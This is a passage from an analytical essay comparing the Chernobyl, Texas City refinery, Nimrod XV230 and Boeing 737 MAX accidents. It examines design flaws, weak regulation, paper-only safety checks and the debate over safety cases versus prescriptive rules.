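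The first of these criticisms is less damning because the operators lacked information. They thought the margin was there to help them balance power across a core 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres wide. Nobody had told them that it also determined whether the emergency button would work. The control room had no display of the margin, and a computer about 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. According to INSAG-1, the operators had a printout showing that the margin was too low and carried on, but the Shteynberg commission found that engineers at another power station had calculated that figure after the accident, from Chernobyl's magnetic tapes.

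Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, thought that even the revised account was wrong. *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) disputes that the high pump flow had brought the incoming water close to boiling, one of the conditions for which INSAG still faulted the plant's operation. Dyatlov was defending his own record, since a court had sent him to prison over the accident. The evidence for the rod defect does not depend on this dispute.

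INSAG also gave more weight to the regulator's failings. The Shteynberg commission had found that Unit 4 broke nine articles of the Soviet nuclear safety regulations in force when it was designed, in ways that bore on the accident. One article required the emergency system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably when the shutdown button was pressed. Another required the designers to list every departure from the rules and get it approved. They listed none, and three state committees approved the safety report in 1975. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

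### Why the first account blamed the operators

INSAG wrote its first report in a week, immediately after an August 1986 meeting in Vienna where Soviet scientists presented their account. The Soviet scientists supplied nearly all the evidence, including the computer modelling. INSAG found the account plausible and did not look for alternatives, although it warned that some details would probably prove wrong. For instance, its evidence for the supposed ban on running below 700 MW was what Soviet experts told its members that week.

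The Soviet scientists did not mention the rod defect, but specialists in their country had known of it for more than two years. Engineers had measured the effect in late 1983 while starting up Chernobyl Unit 4 and a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania. That December, the Kurchatov Institute, which was scientifically responsible for the RBMK, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown might add power. In 1984 the chief designer told the plants that he intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 of the 211, but nobody added this limit to the operating procedures.

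Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor-safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, A. P. Aleksandrov, blaming the design of the core rather than the operators. He repeated this to the country's leaders on 9 May. By the end of the month, experts from the power ministry had also identified the control rods as a cause. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government council. According to the Shteynberg commission, the council gave too little attention to calculations that pointed to the design, and reduced the causes to staff errors. This led to the one-sided account given in Vienna. Aleksandrov was presiding over a judgement on a reactor for which his own institute was responsible, though the commission did not discuss his motives.

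INSAG's search for causes in 1986 thus stopped at human error partly because the people supplying the evidence had left out the effect of the control rods. The omission came to light because analysts working with the data from Vienna found that steam alone did not easily produce a power surge as large as the one the Soviet scientists had described. They looked for another mechanism and proposed that the rods had contributed, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

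The first explanation still appears in some places despite the correction. A fact file from the European Nuclear Society, an association of nuclear professionals, attributes the accident to operators who switched off safety systems.

### Changes to the other reactors

Soviet authorities announced the main technical measures less than six weeks after the explosion, while officials were still settling on the operators as the cause. Some measures changed the reactors themselves:

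- Plants put up to 90 fixed absorbers in each core and used richer fuel to compensate. This weakened the void effect itself, so it ranks highest in the hierarchy of controls.
- New rods had longer absorbing sections and no column of water beneath the graphite. They went in within 12 seconds instead of 18.
- A separate emergency system could insert 24 additional rods in under 2.5 seconds.
- Control rooms received a numerical display of the reactivity margin.

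Others changed how people ran them:

- Staff could no longer run a reactor steadily below 700 MW.
- The margin at which they had to shut down rose from 15 rods to 30, and the normal working margin to between 43 and 48.
- Staff could not bypass the emergency protection while the reactor was producing power, and any bypass needed two keys.

INSAG had not verified these changes. It introduced most of them in 1992 with the words "INSAG has been told". It also warned that the richer fuel would help only if plants did not use it to keep fuel in the reactor for longer, so this design improvement still depended on an operating rule.

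No RBMK has had a comparable accident since Chernobyl. This is weak evidence that the changes made afterward worked, because RBMKs had already run for more than 100 reactor-years before Chernobyl without one. The authorities also changed the equipment and the procedures at about the same time, so the record cannot show how much each contributed.

### Whether better rules would have been enough

The strongest evidence that the design was the larger hazard is a scenario in which the operators break no rule. The Shteynberg commission considered a reactor at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, that automatically cut its output after a fault. About an hour later, with the reactor at 200 to 300 MW, xenon buildup could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods. Trying to shut the reactor down could then have repeated the accident. A break in a large cooling pipe could have been as destructive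 in the state the reactor had reached on the night of the accident. A more disciplined crew would have made an explosion less likely on 26 April, but the hazard would have remained at every RBMK.

The operators do not seem to have been unusual either, since Soviet psychologists found them no better and no worse than staff at other nuclear plants. The designers had relied on ordinary operators to do what equipment should have done. A. K. Kalugin, whom the commission quotes as representing the Kurchatov Institute's side, traced this to military reactors, which had run for years without accidents, convincing their designers that correct instructions were enough.

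Yet the dangerous design was partly a result of weak regulation. An early draft of the RBMK had absorbers as long as the core and 68 emergency rods, while Unit 4 had 5-metre absorbers and 24 emergency rods. The designers also kept fuel in the core longer to save money, which made the void effect stronger. After an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975, the Kurchatov Institute called for a second, faster shutdown system. A ministry commission recommended more calculations to check whether the existing system was adequate, and engineers installed a faster one only after the Chernobyl accident. Officials attributed the 1975 accident to a manufacturing defect, and the operators at Chernobyl never learned its real causes.

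An independent regulator could have acted on any of these warnings. INSAG thought that a competent outside review would surely have found the faults, and that this review and formal approval of changes would together have done much to prevent the accident. That judgement cannot be tested, but the speed of the repairs supports it. One of the first measures in 1986 was to reset the switches that limited how far the rods could be withdrawn, so that the rods stayed 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers could have done this when they discovered the defect in 1983.

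A regulator would still have had to insist on a change to the equipment. The chief designer instead proposed a rule that no more than 150 rods could be withdrawn. The Shteynberg commission calculated that a plant could have obeyed this rule with a reactivity margin of only three to five rods, less than Unit 4 had when it exploded.

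## Texas City refinery, 2005: a hazard that was known and not removed

The BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a vent open to the air, of a kind that the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, had called unsafe in 1992. BP's own engineers proposed changing it in 2002. The danger was no secret, unlike the control-rod defect at Chernobyl, which Soviet specialists knew about for more than two years before the accident but the operators did not. On 23 March 2005 flammable liquid shot out of the vent and the vapour exploded. The accident killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Amoco had also left the vent in place before BP took over the refinery in the two companies' 1999 merger.

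### How the tower overflowed

The liquid came from a 52-metre distillation tower that separated raffinate, a petrol ingredient, into light and heavy parts. In normal use, only the bottom few metres held liquid. Staff were restarting the tower after a month of maintenance. Amoco had calculated in 1996 that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation.

The night shift partly filled the tower and stopped. When the day shift resumed at 9:51 a.m., the procedure required staff to open a valve at the bottom of the tower to send heavy raffinate to storage. The control board operator kept it closed because he understood from a hurried conversation that the heavy raffinate tanks were full. The colleague he had spoken to thought they had been discussing the light raffinate tanks. Staff pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours while none came out.

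Almost every instrument that could have revealed the mistake was faulty or of little use:

- The level transmitter covered only the bottom 2.7 metres. Its calibration was wrong, and once liquid had submerged it, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the tower warmed up. It therefore showed the level sinking from 97% to 78% of its range while the liquid rose to 48 metres. The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the reading looked right.
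- One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on all day. Operators were used to this, since the same alarm had been on for more than 50 hours in total during the last 19 start-ups. A second, independent alarm never sounded.
- Residue had made the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, unreadable for several years.
- A flow meter showed 4,300 barrels a day leaving the tower when little or nothing was.

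At 12:42 p.m. the operator began to open the valve, but at first this made an overflow more likely. Hot liquid leaving the bottom of the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded, and at 1:14 p.m. they spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe roughly tripled the pressure at the valves, which opened as designed and stayed open for six minutes.

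### The vent

The relief valves released about 51,900 gallons into a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting emergency discharges, with a 34-metre stack on top. The drum and stack could hold 22,800 gallons in total. Much of the liquid drained into a sewer, and about 7,600 gallons came out of the top of the stack. An idling pickup truck most probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people who died were contractors who were not needed for the start-up. They were in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 37 metres from the drum.

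Most refineries' safer alternative is a flare system, in which a large enough drum holds the liquid and a burner destroys the gas. CSB lists the occasions on which the refinery's owners could have made the change:

| Year | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | The refinery installed the drum and stack | No flare |
| 1991 | Amoco drew up a strategy for flares and blowdown drums | The drum stayed |
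| 1992 | OSHA cited a similar drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe | OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement, after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards |
| 1993 | An Amoco project on regulation raised the removal of the drums again | The drum stayed |
| 1997 | Amoco replaced the drum and stack | It fitted similar equipment, although its own standard called for a flare or the like after a major modification |
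| 2002 | BP engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare | BP chose a cheaper option |

In 1992 an outside regulator identified the fault in the drum's design, but the industry's own standards allowed it. The American fire code had similarly allowed staff readings in place of an independent detector on petrol tanks. By 1997 Amoco had a stricter rule of its own but did not follow it. CSB's investigators said cost was one reason for keeping the drum, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

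In the years before 2005, the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Four releases since 1995 had formed vapour clouds at ground level that did not ignite, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. CSB found that neither Amoco nor BP had investigated the eight incidents.

### Injury rates

BP's managers relied heavily on the refinery's low personal injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. The refinery had about 1,800 BP employees, so a rate of 1 would mean 18 injuries a year. If a campaign about gloves and handrails prevented nine of them, the rate would halve, but the vent would be just as dangerous. A vapour cloud that drifts away without igniting does not affect the rate. Even a death barely changes it, because BP counted a death the same as any other injury. Twenty-three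 workers had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion.

At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned a review by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). Former secretary of state James Baker chaired the panel, whose members included Nancy Leveson, Dennis Hendershot and Isadore Rosenthal. CBS News reported that the panel concluded BP had reduced personal injuries and mistaken this for evidence that its processes were safe.

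The panel also found significant process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. The other four had similar weaknesses but no accident on the scale of Texas City's, which makes the explosion there harder to explain by management alone. The panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion.

OSHA also paid too little attention to process hazards. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and had few inspectors trained to examine a refinery's processes. It inspected Texas City several times in the years before 2005, mostly after deaths, but did not make a planned process-safety inspection there a priority. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, the largest fine OSHA had issued up to then. The 1992 process-safety rule therefore covered many of the refinery's faults, but nobody had thoroughly checked whether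 BP was complying with it.

### Audits and paperwork

BP's internal checks found the danger. A 2002 study warned of an impending major incident. A 2003 audit described the condition of the refinery's infrastructure and assets as "poor", and a 2004 review of audits across the BP group found "systemic underlying issues". A statement of key risks for 2005 included the words "Texas City kills someone".

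BP responded, for instance with an infrastructure programme, but it also set a target of cutting the budget by 25% in 2005, after a similar target in 1999. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The CSB described the managers' typical response to the surveys and audits as "too little, too late". No member of BP's board was responsible for checking how well the company prevented major accidents, so no director had the job of following up on the findings. Managers who received the reports also had a low injury rate to reassure them.

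Other checks existed mainly on paper. The day before the explosion, technicians were testing critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. The supervisor then initialled the procedure as if the tests were complete. A trainee signed off that staffing was adequate because his supervisor told him to. Managers certified every year that the start-up procedure was up to date, although operators routinely departed from it. An auditor who read only these forms would have concluded that the refinery followed its rules. Naval audits work much better, partly because the inspectors can stop a vessel from sailing.

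### Would one remedy have prevented the deaths?

In May 2005 BP issued a statement blaming its staff's mistakes. But its interim report that month also listed the design of the blowdown stack and the location of the trailers among four critical factors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). BP's investigators concluded that the accident would not have happened if any one of the four had been absent.

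Following the rules would have prevented the disaster. If the operator had kept the valve in automatic mode, as the procedure required, liquid would have left the tower. BP also required a pre-start-up review in which managers confirmed that non-essential people had left the area, but nobody carried it out because the coordinator responsible did not know that it applied.

The operators departed from the procedure because the furnace could shut down or suffer damage if the level fell too low, and the level often swung widely during start-ups. Only one of the last 19 start-ups had kept both the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limits. Telling staff to follow the procedure would have been a weak remedy unless BP had also corrected the procedure and the equipment. The review might have failed too, since supervisors readily signed for checks that nobody had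 finished.

In CSB's judgement, a flare would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity. The drum would have had to be large enough to hold the liquid, because a flare cannot safely burn a flood of it. The old drum and stack overflowed by 7,600 gallons, about a third of their capacity, even though much of the liquid drained into the sewer, which was itself unsafe. A properly sized system would have worked whatever caused the overflow, whether a misheard instruction or a faulty transmitter. An automatic cut-off for the incoming liquid could have acted earlier, but the tower had none. A cut-off would also have needed a working level sensor, and the tower's independent alarm switch had failed without anyone noticing.

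Moving the trailers would have saved most or all of the 15 lives, although the explosion would still have happened. It was also the quickest remedy, since BP could have done it cheaply before the start-up. Where trailers stand is partly a matter of design, like the distance of the control room from the plant at Flixborough, but trailers are easy to move back, so a rule is needed as well.

Better management is harder to test as a remedy, because managers prevent accidents through the other remedies. More money would have saved lives only if BP had spent it on something like a flare, working instruments or a second control-board operator. A staffing assessment had recommended a second operator for every start-up of the unit. The shortage of money was also not the whole problem, since Amoco was already defending the open stack in 1992, seven years before BP's first 25% cost-cutting target.

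The strongest evidence for blaming management comes from the months after the explosion. In July 2005 a pipe failure at the refinery caused a fire and $30 million of damage, and in August another failure caused $2 million of damage. A flare on the unit that exploded would have prevented neither. The CSB blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP, and these explain the refinery's record better than the vent does. But a flare would have been a more dependable way to prevent the 15 deaths than better management, because it did not require BP to become a well-run company first.

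### What changed in industry and in US rules

According to CSB, BP promised to eliminate open blowdown drums from its sites and to move trailers out of hazardous areas. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry body that writes many refinery standards, agreed to produce new guidelines on trailers. CSB also asked it to add a warning about the drums to its guide to pressure-relief systems, and asked OSHA to run a national inspection programme on them. AIHA (2025), an association of occupational-health specialists, reported that CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations by 2025. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (CSB, 2025) nevertheless links Texas City to a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries that the Baker panel had criticised.

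The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs a separate programme for preventing chemical accidents, tightened its rules in 2017, repealed several major provisions in 2019, and restored and expanded many of them in 2024. The 2024 rule required refineries and chemical plants with the most strictly regulated processes to carry out a safer technology and alternatives analysis, a search for inherently safer designs and other improvements. Some also had to assess whether the changes were practicable and put certain measures in place. These duties were due to begin in May 2027, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

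In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to undo much of this. About 1,500 existing plants would no longer have to do the analysis, although new facilities still would, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*. On 24 September 2026, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal. The law firm Sidley (2026) expects a court challenge to any final rule, as happened with each earlier version.

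EPA's main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the new duties applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The accident count is a better measure than an injury rate because it counts process failures. But it weights every accident equally, so a year with one disaster like Texas City would look better than a year with two small releases. It also cannot be used to estimate how many accidents the analysis would have prevented, since most plants have not yet had to do one.

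At Texas City, requiring BP only to analyse safer designs might have achieved little, because its engineers had already identified a flare as a safer design in 2002 and the company had turned it down. Requiring BP to install the flare would have mattered more, but the rule would have had to cover existing plants, because the refinery had been using the drum and stack since the 1950s.

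## Nimrod XV230: a safety case that missed a design fault

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fatal hazard had already been listed in a safety case, a study meant to find and deal with such dangers, but the officials responsible had rated it as tolerable. BP's engineers had likewise recognised the dangerous vent at Texas City, but the company kept it. Engineers still disagree about whether the safety case method failed or the people using it did.

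### How a safety case works

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, divides a safety case into claims, argument and evidence. A claim might be that a fire in the cargo hold will not bring down an aircraft, and the evidence could be tests of a system that detects and puts out fires. The argument explains why the tests are enough to support the claim, and it has to cover what happens if the fire system itself fails and whether installing it creates new dangers. An engineer who cannot complete the argument has a reason to change the design, which is easiest before the aircraft is built.

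The main alternative to a safety case is to certify a system against a standard. The experts who write a standard presumably have an argument for each requirement, but they seldom record it. A manufacturer supplies the evidence the standard requires. If its aircraft has an unusual feature that the standard does not cover, the gap may go unnoticed. A safety case can address such a feature, but its writers lack the collective experience behind a standard.

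The safety case comes from Britain's nuclear industry, where a 1965 law required operators to keep one. It spread after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people and destroyed the North Sea oil platform, according to HSE. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, some of which led to a successful prosecution of the operator, Occidental. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the system had put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety. He proposed that each operator write a comprehensive safety case and that the regulator continuously review it, the energy minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

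The resulting regulations took effect offshore in May 1993. They are largely management-based, since the operator chooses the controls, but Cullen also kept some prescriptive rules. Military aircraft have needed safety cases since September 2002.

### How the Nimrod caught fire

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider issues behind the crash, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reprints, he traced the fire to three design decisions over 20 years:

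| Date | Company | Change | What it contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1969 | Hawker Siddeley | Fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines | A hot pipe close to fuel pipes |
| About 1979 | British Aerospace | Added a cooling pack that drew hot air from the duct | More time with hot air in the duct |
| About 1989 | British Aerospace | Made air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent | A way for fuel to overflow in flight |

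The duct let the crew shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another. The Society of Petroleum Engineers describes it as running along the bottom of a bay beside one of the fuel tanks. The crew needed the duct only occasionally until the cooling pack was added. After that, it held hot air whenever the pack was running, according to a post in the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

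Each of the three changes had a sensible purpose, and the fire could start without any of them malfunctioning. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and ignited on the duct. The accident resembles the Mars Polar Lander crash, in which parts that met their specifications interacted badly. The Nimrod crew could do nothing about the fire because they could not reach that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

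Some doubt remains about where the fuel came from. Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recording equipment. Haddon-Cave considered a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source, the coroner disagreed with him, and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said that nobody would ever determine the cause for certain. But every sequence Haddon-Cave considered possible involves a hot duct close to fuel, so the design was at fault whichever one happened.

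### How the hazard got through three organisations

BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ, a defence-technology company, worked on the Nimrod's safety case from April 2001 to March 2005. It cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The aircraft had been in service for three decades, so they could not use the safety case to shape its original design, but they could have used it to find faults and recommend modifications.

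BAE Systems did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work on them unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left Open or Unclassified.

The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third phase. Its leaders had given the job to a relatively junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

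Staff at QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Their approval was therefore no evidence that the reports were right, but it may well have reassured the people at the ministry who relied on it.

In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a duct supplying the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call". The project team still had about four months to reconsider its rating.

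He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety. The most likely source of the fuel was the permanent refuelling equipment, which dated from about 1989 and so had been on the aircraft for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began. The fleet had also been busy in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and an aircraft's past record is a poor guide to its safety if its use changes.

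The other reason is statistical. Regulators of civil aircraft aim for a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour for each kind of catastrophic failure. Rushby explains the figure with an imaginary fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If fires of the Nimrod's kind occurred at a rate of three per 10 million hours, this fleet would still have about a 5% chance of never having one. A clean record over that many hours therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate 300 times the civil target, and a military patrol fleet would normally fly far fewer hours, so someone had to examine the design itself.

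### Cuts at the Ministry of Defence

The project team also had other work to do. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a ministry that had been told to save money and reorganise. Its logistics organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut costs by 20% over about five years. The ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and largely stopped full airworthiness audits. The team's leader felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of supervision above him.

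A 1998 review of the Nimrod fleet had warned that resources were shrinking while demands grew. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a ministry meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The fleet was due to retire in 2006, but its replacement was late, so the ministry kept the ageing aircraft flying longer with fewer people to look after them.

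Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of the team's managers but did not excuse them. He also compared the organisational causes with those at Texas City. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he called the fire "a pure technical failure" and said the deeper causes were organisational and managerial. Both descriptions are right, and which cause counts as primary again depends on the stop rule.

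His claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash is plausible, but only if somebody had acted on it. One remedy needed no new equipment. After the crash the RAF stopped refuelling the Nimrod in the air, as the Ministry of Defence confirmed, which removed the most likely source of the fuel. Before the crash, with the aircraft in demand for two wars, commanders might have been less willing to give up refuelling because of an entry in a hazard log.

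### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he proposed shorter documents, written in-house and renamed "Risk Cases" to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The British military kept safety cases for its aircraft, and its manual on them, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls that Nimrod revealed.

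Leveson thinks the problem goes deeper. She was an expert consultant to the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 blowout of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Many people were then saying that safety cases would solve the American industry's troubles. She studied them and, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argued against basing American regulation on them.

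Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is. The regulator who reads the safety case may adopt the same outlook.

The Nimrod case shows how the question engineers are asked can affect what they find. Engineers asked to show that the aircraft was safe could cite 30 years of flying, but if asked how fuel in that bay could catch fire, they would have had to look at the pipes and find out what was hot. Leveson's method, STPA, starts with questions like the second. So does a zonal hazard analysis, in which engineers go through an aircraft area by area and look for equipment that is dangerous to have side by side. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, now advises that aircraft that have been modified or have served for some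 time will probably need a zonal analysis of the whole aircraft.

Leveson (2014) said in *NYTimes*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and she blamed this bias. She added that a firm following a required process avoids the bias because the firm does not choose which information to give the regulator.

That overstates the advantage of a required process, which can also be done only on paper, as the unfinished alarm tests at Texas City showed. The Nimrod forum post also claims that the aircraft's ducts did not comply with the military design standard, and that some of the records showing how the ministry approved the original design are missing. If so, a prescriptive rule had failed to prevent the fault decades before anyone wrote the safety case.

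### The defenders' reply

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator, answers Leveson by defending the oil industry's version of the safety case. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger, and says this is why the British and Australian systems depend on a regulator who rigorously challenges each case. He criticises Leveson for saying little about the regulator's role and thinks she relies too heavily on Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed model. Wilkinson helped develop the British system and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending his own work.

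He is right about the difference. The Nimrod's safety case went for approval to the project team that had commissioned it and written its last part, whereas an oil company has to satisfy a separate public body. Haddon-Cave saw the same weakness and recommended an independent airworthiness authority for the military.

Other engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to bias. The US aviation regulator relies on manufacturers' employees for much of its checking, and Ladkin (2014), a professor at Bielefeld University, asked in the same mailing-list thread why those employees would be any less biased. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it, though this is only one person's experience. *Confirmation Bias within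 Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without the bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at the University of York, regard confirmation bias as a credible objection to safety cases but reject some others, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only after development has ended.

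Nimrod supports Leveson's argument in one respect, because the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" clearly shows the bias she describes. But that bias cannot explain why BAE left 40% of the hazards open, or why QinetiQ's staff signed for reports they had not read. Those failures would have undermined any method. A sceptical outsider with the power to refuse approval could have caught them by asking to see the open hazards.

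### Whether safety cases reduced offshore accidents

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her claim. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations came in, so they cannot show whether accidents fell then.

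Injury rates would not settle the matter either, as Texas City showed, and disasters are too rare to reveal a trend. If a disaster like Piper Alpha happened once in 25 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of none in the next 25 years even if the new regulations had no effect. Twenty-five years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the regulations worked. The government also made other changes after Piper Alpha, since only some of Cullen's 106 recommendations concerned safety cases.

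The main study that both sides cite is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra for HSE. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how firms identify and control hazards. Some firms had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on whether safety culture had improved were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, so its findings are largely about what people in the industry believed. They support the claim that safety cases lead firms to find more hazards, but do not show how many accidents this prevented.

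Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities work either. Standards appear to have a better record in aircraft software, where certification relies mainly on them. In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. He gave the standards some of the credit, but also thought it mattered that airliners are much alike and change slowly, and that a few experienced companies build them. Offshore installations vary far more, and Wilkinson argues that no set of detailed rules could have kept up with them.

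## Boeing 737 MAX: a dangerous design that passed certification

The good record of airliner software that Rushby described in 2011 lasted seven more years. On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and in response software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

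The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or its delegate, that a product meets stated requirements. Two reviews examined how the MAX passed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that the FAA set up with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The two reports agree on most of the facts but differ on how much to blame the FAA.

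### What the software was for

The MAX was the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines were larger, and their position on the wing tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. American rules specify how an airliner must handle as it approaches a stall.

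Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS to satisfy a safety rule. JATR concluded that without it the aircraft might have failed the handling requirements at high speed. It is less clear that the aircraft would have been dangerous. When Boeing flew tight turns at up to about twice the force of gravity with MCAS switched off, it found no unsafe characteristics. That finding did not cover low-speed stalls, which JATR asked the FAA to examine.

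### One sensor and a stronger push

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed turns and let it move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switches, the software reset itself and could move the stabiliser again seconds later.

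The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House committee that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could act repeatedly. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016, after a test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, but that a pilot could fight the software and end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

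The software did what Boeing had specified. Checking every line against the specification would not have revealed the fault, because the specification itself required MCAS to act on one reading and put no limit on the total movement. The Mars Polar Lander had crashed for a similar reason. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper that applies lessons from past disasters to AI, explains that a component can be correct only for the conditions its designers foresaw.

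The MAX is a less clear-cut example of a dangerous design than the lander, because a sensor did give false readings. But sensors on airliners sometimes fail, and designers have to plan for it. Boeing created the hazard when it designed MCAS so that one bad reading could move the stabiliser. The House committee found that the finished system also violated Boeing's broader requirement that MCAS should "not interfere with dive recovery". Testing MCAS against that requirement with a false sensor reading could have revealed the fault.

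Boeing had some reason for confidence, since a version of MCAS already flew on a military tanker. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that its performance there was sufficient evidence. But JATR found important differences in what the two versions did and how they did it. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying had similarly reassured its assessors, and in both cases the good record came from a different configuration.

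### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had placed 200 firm orders and held options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

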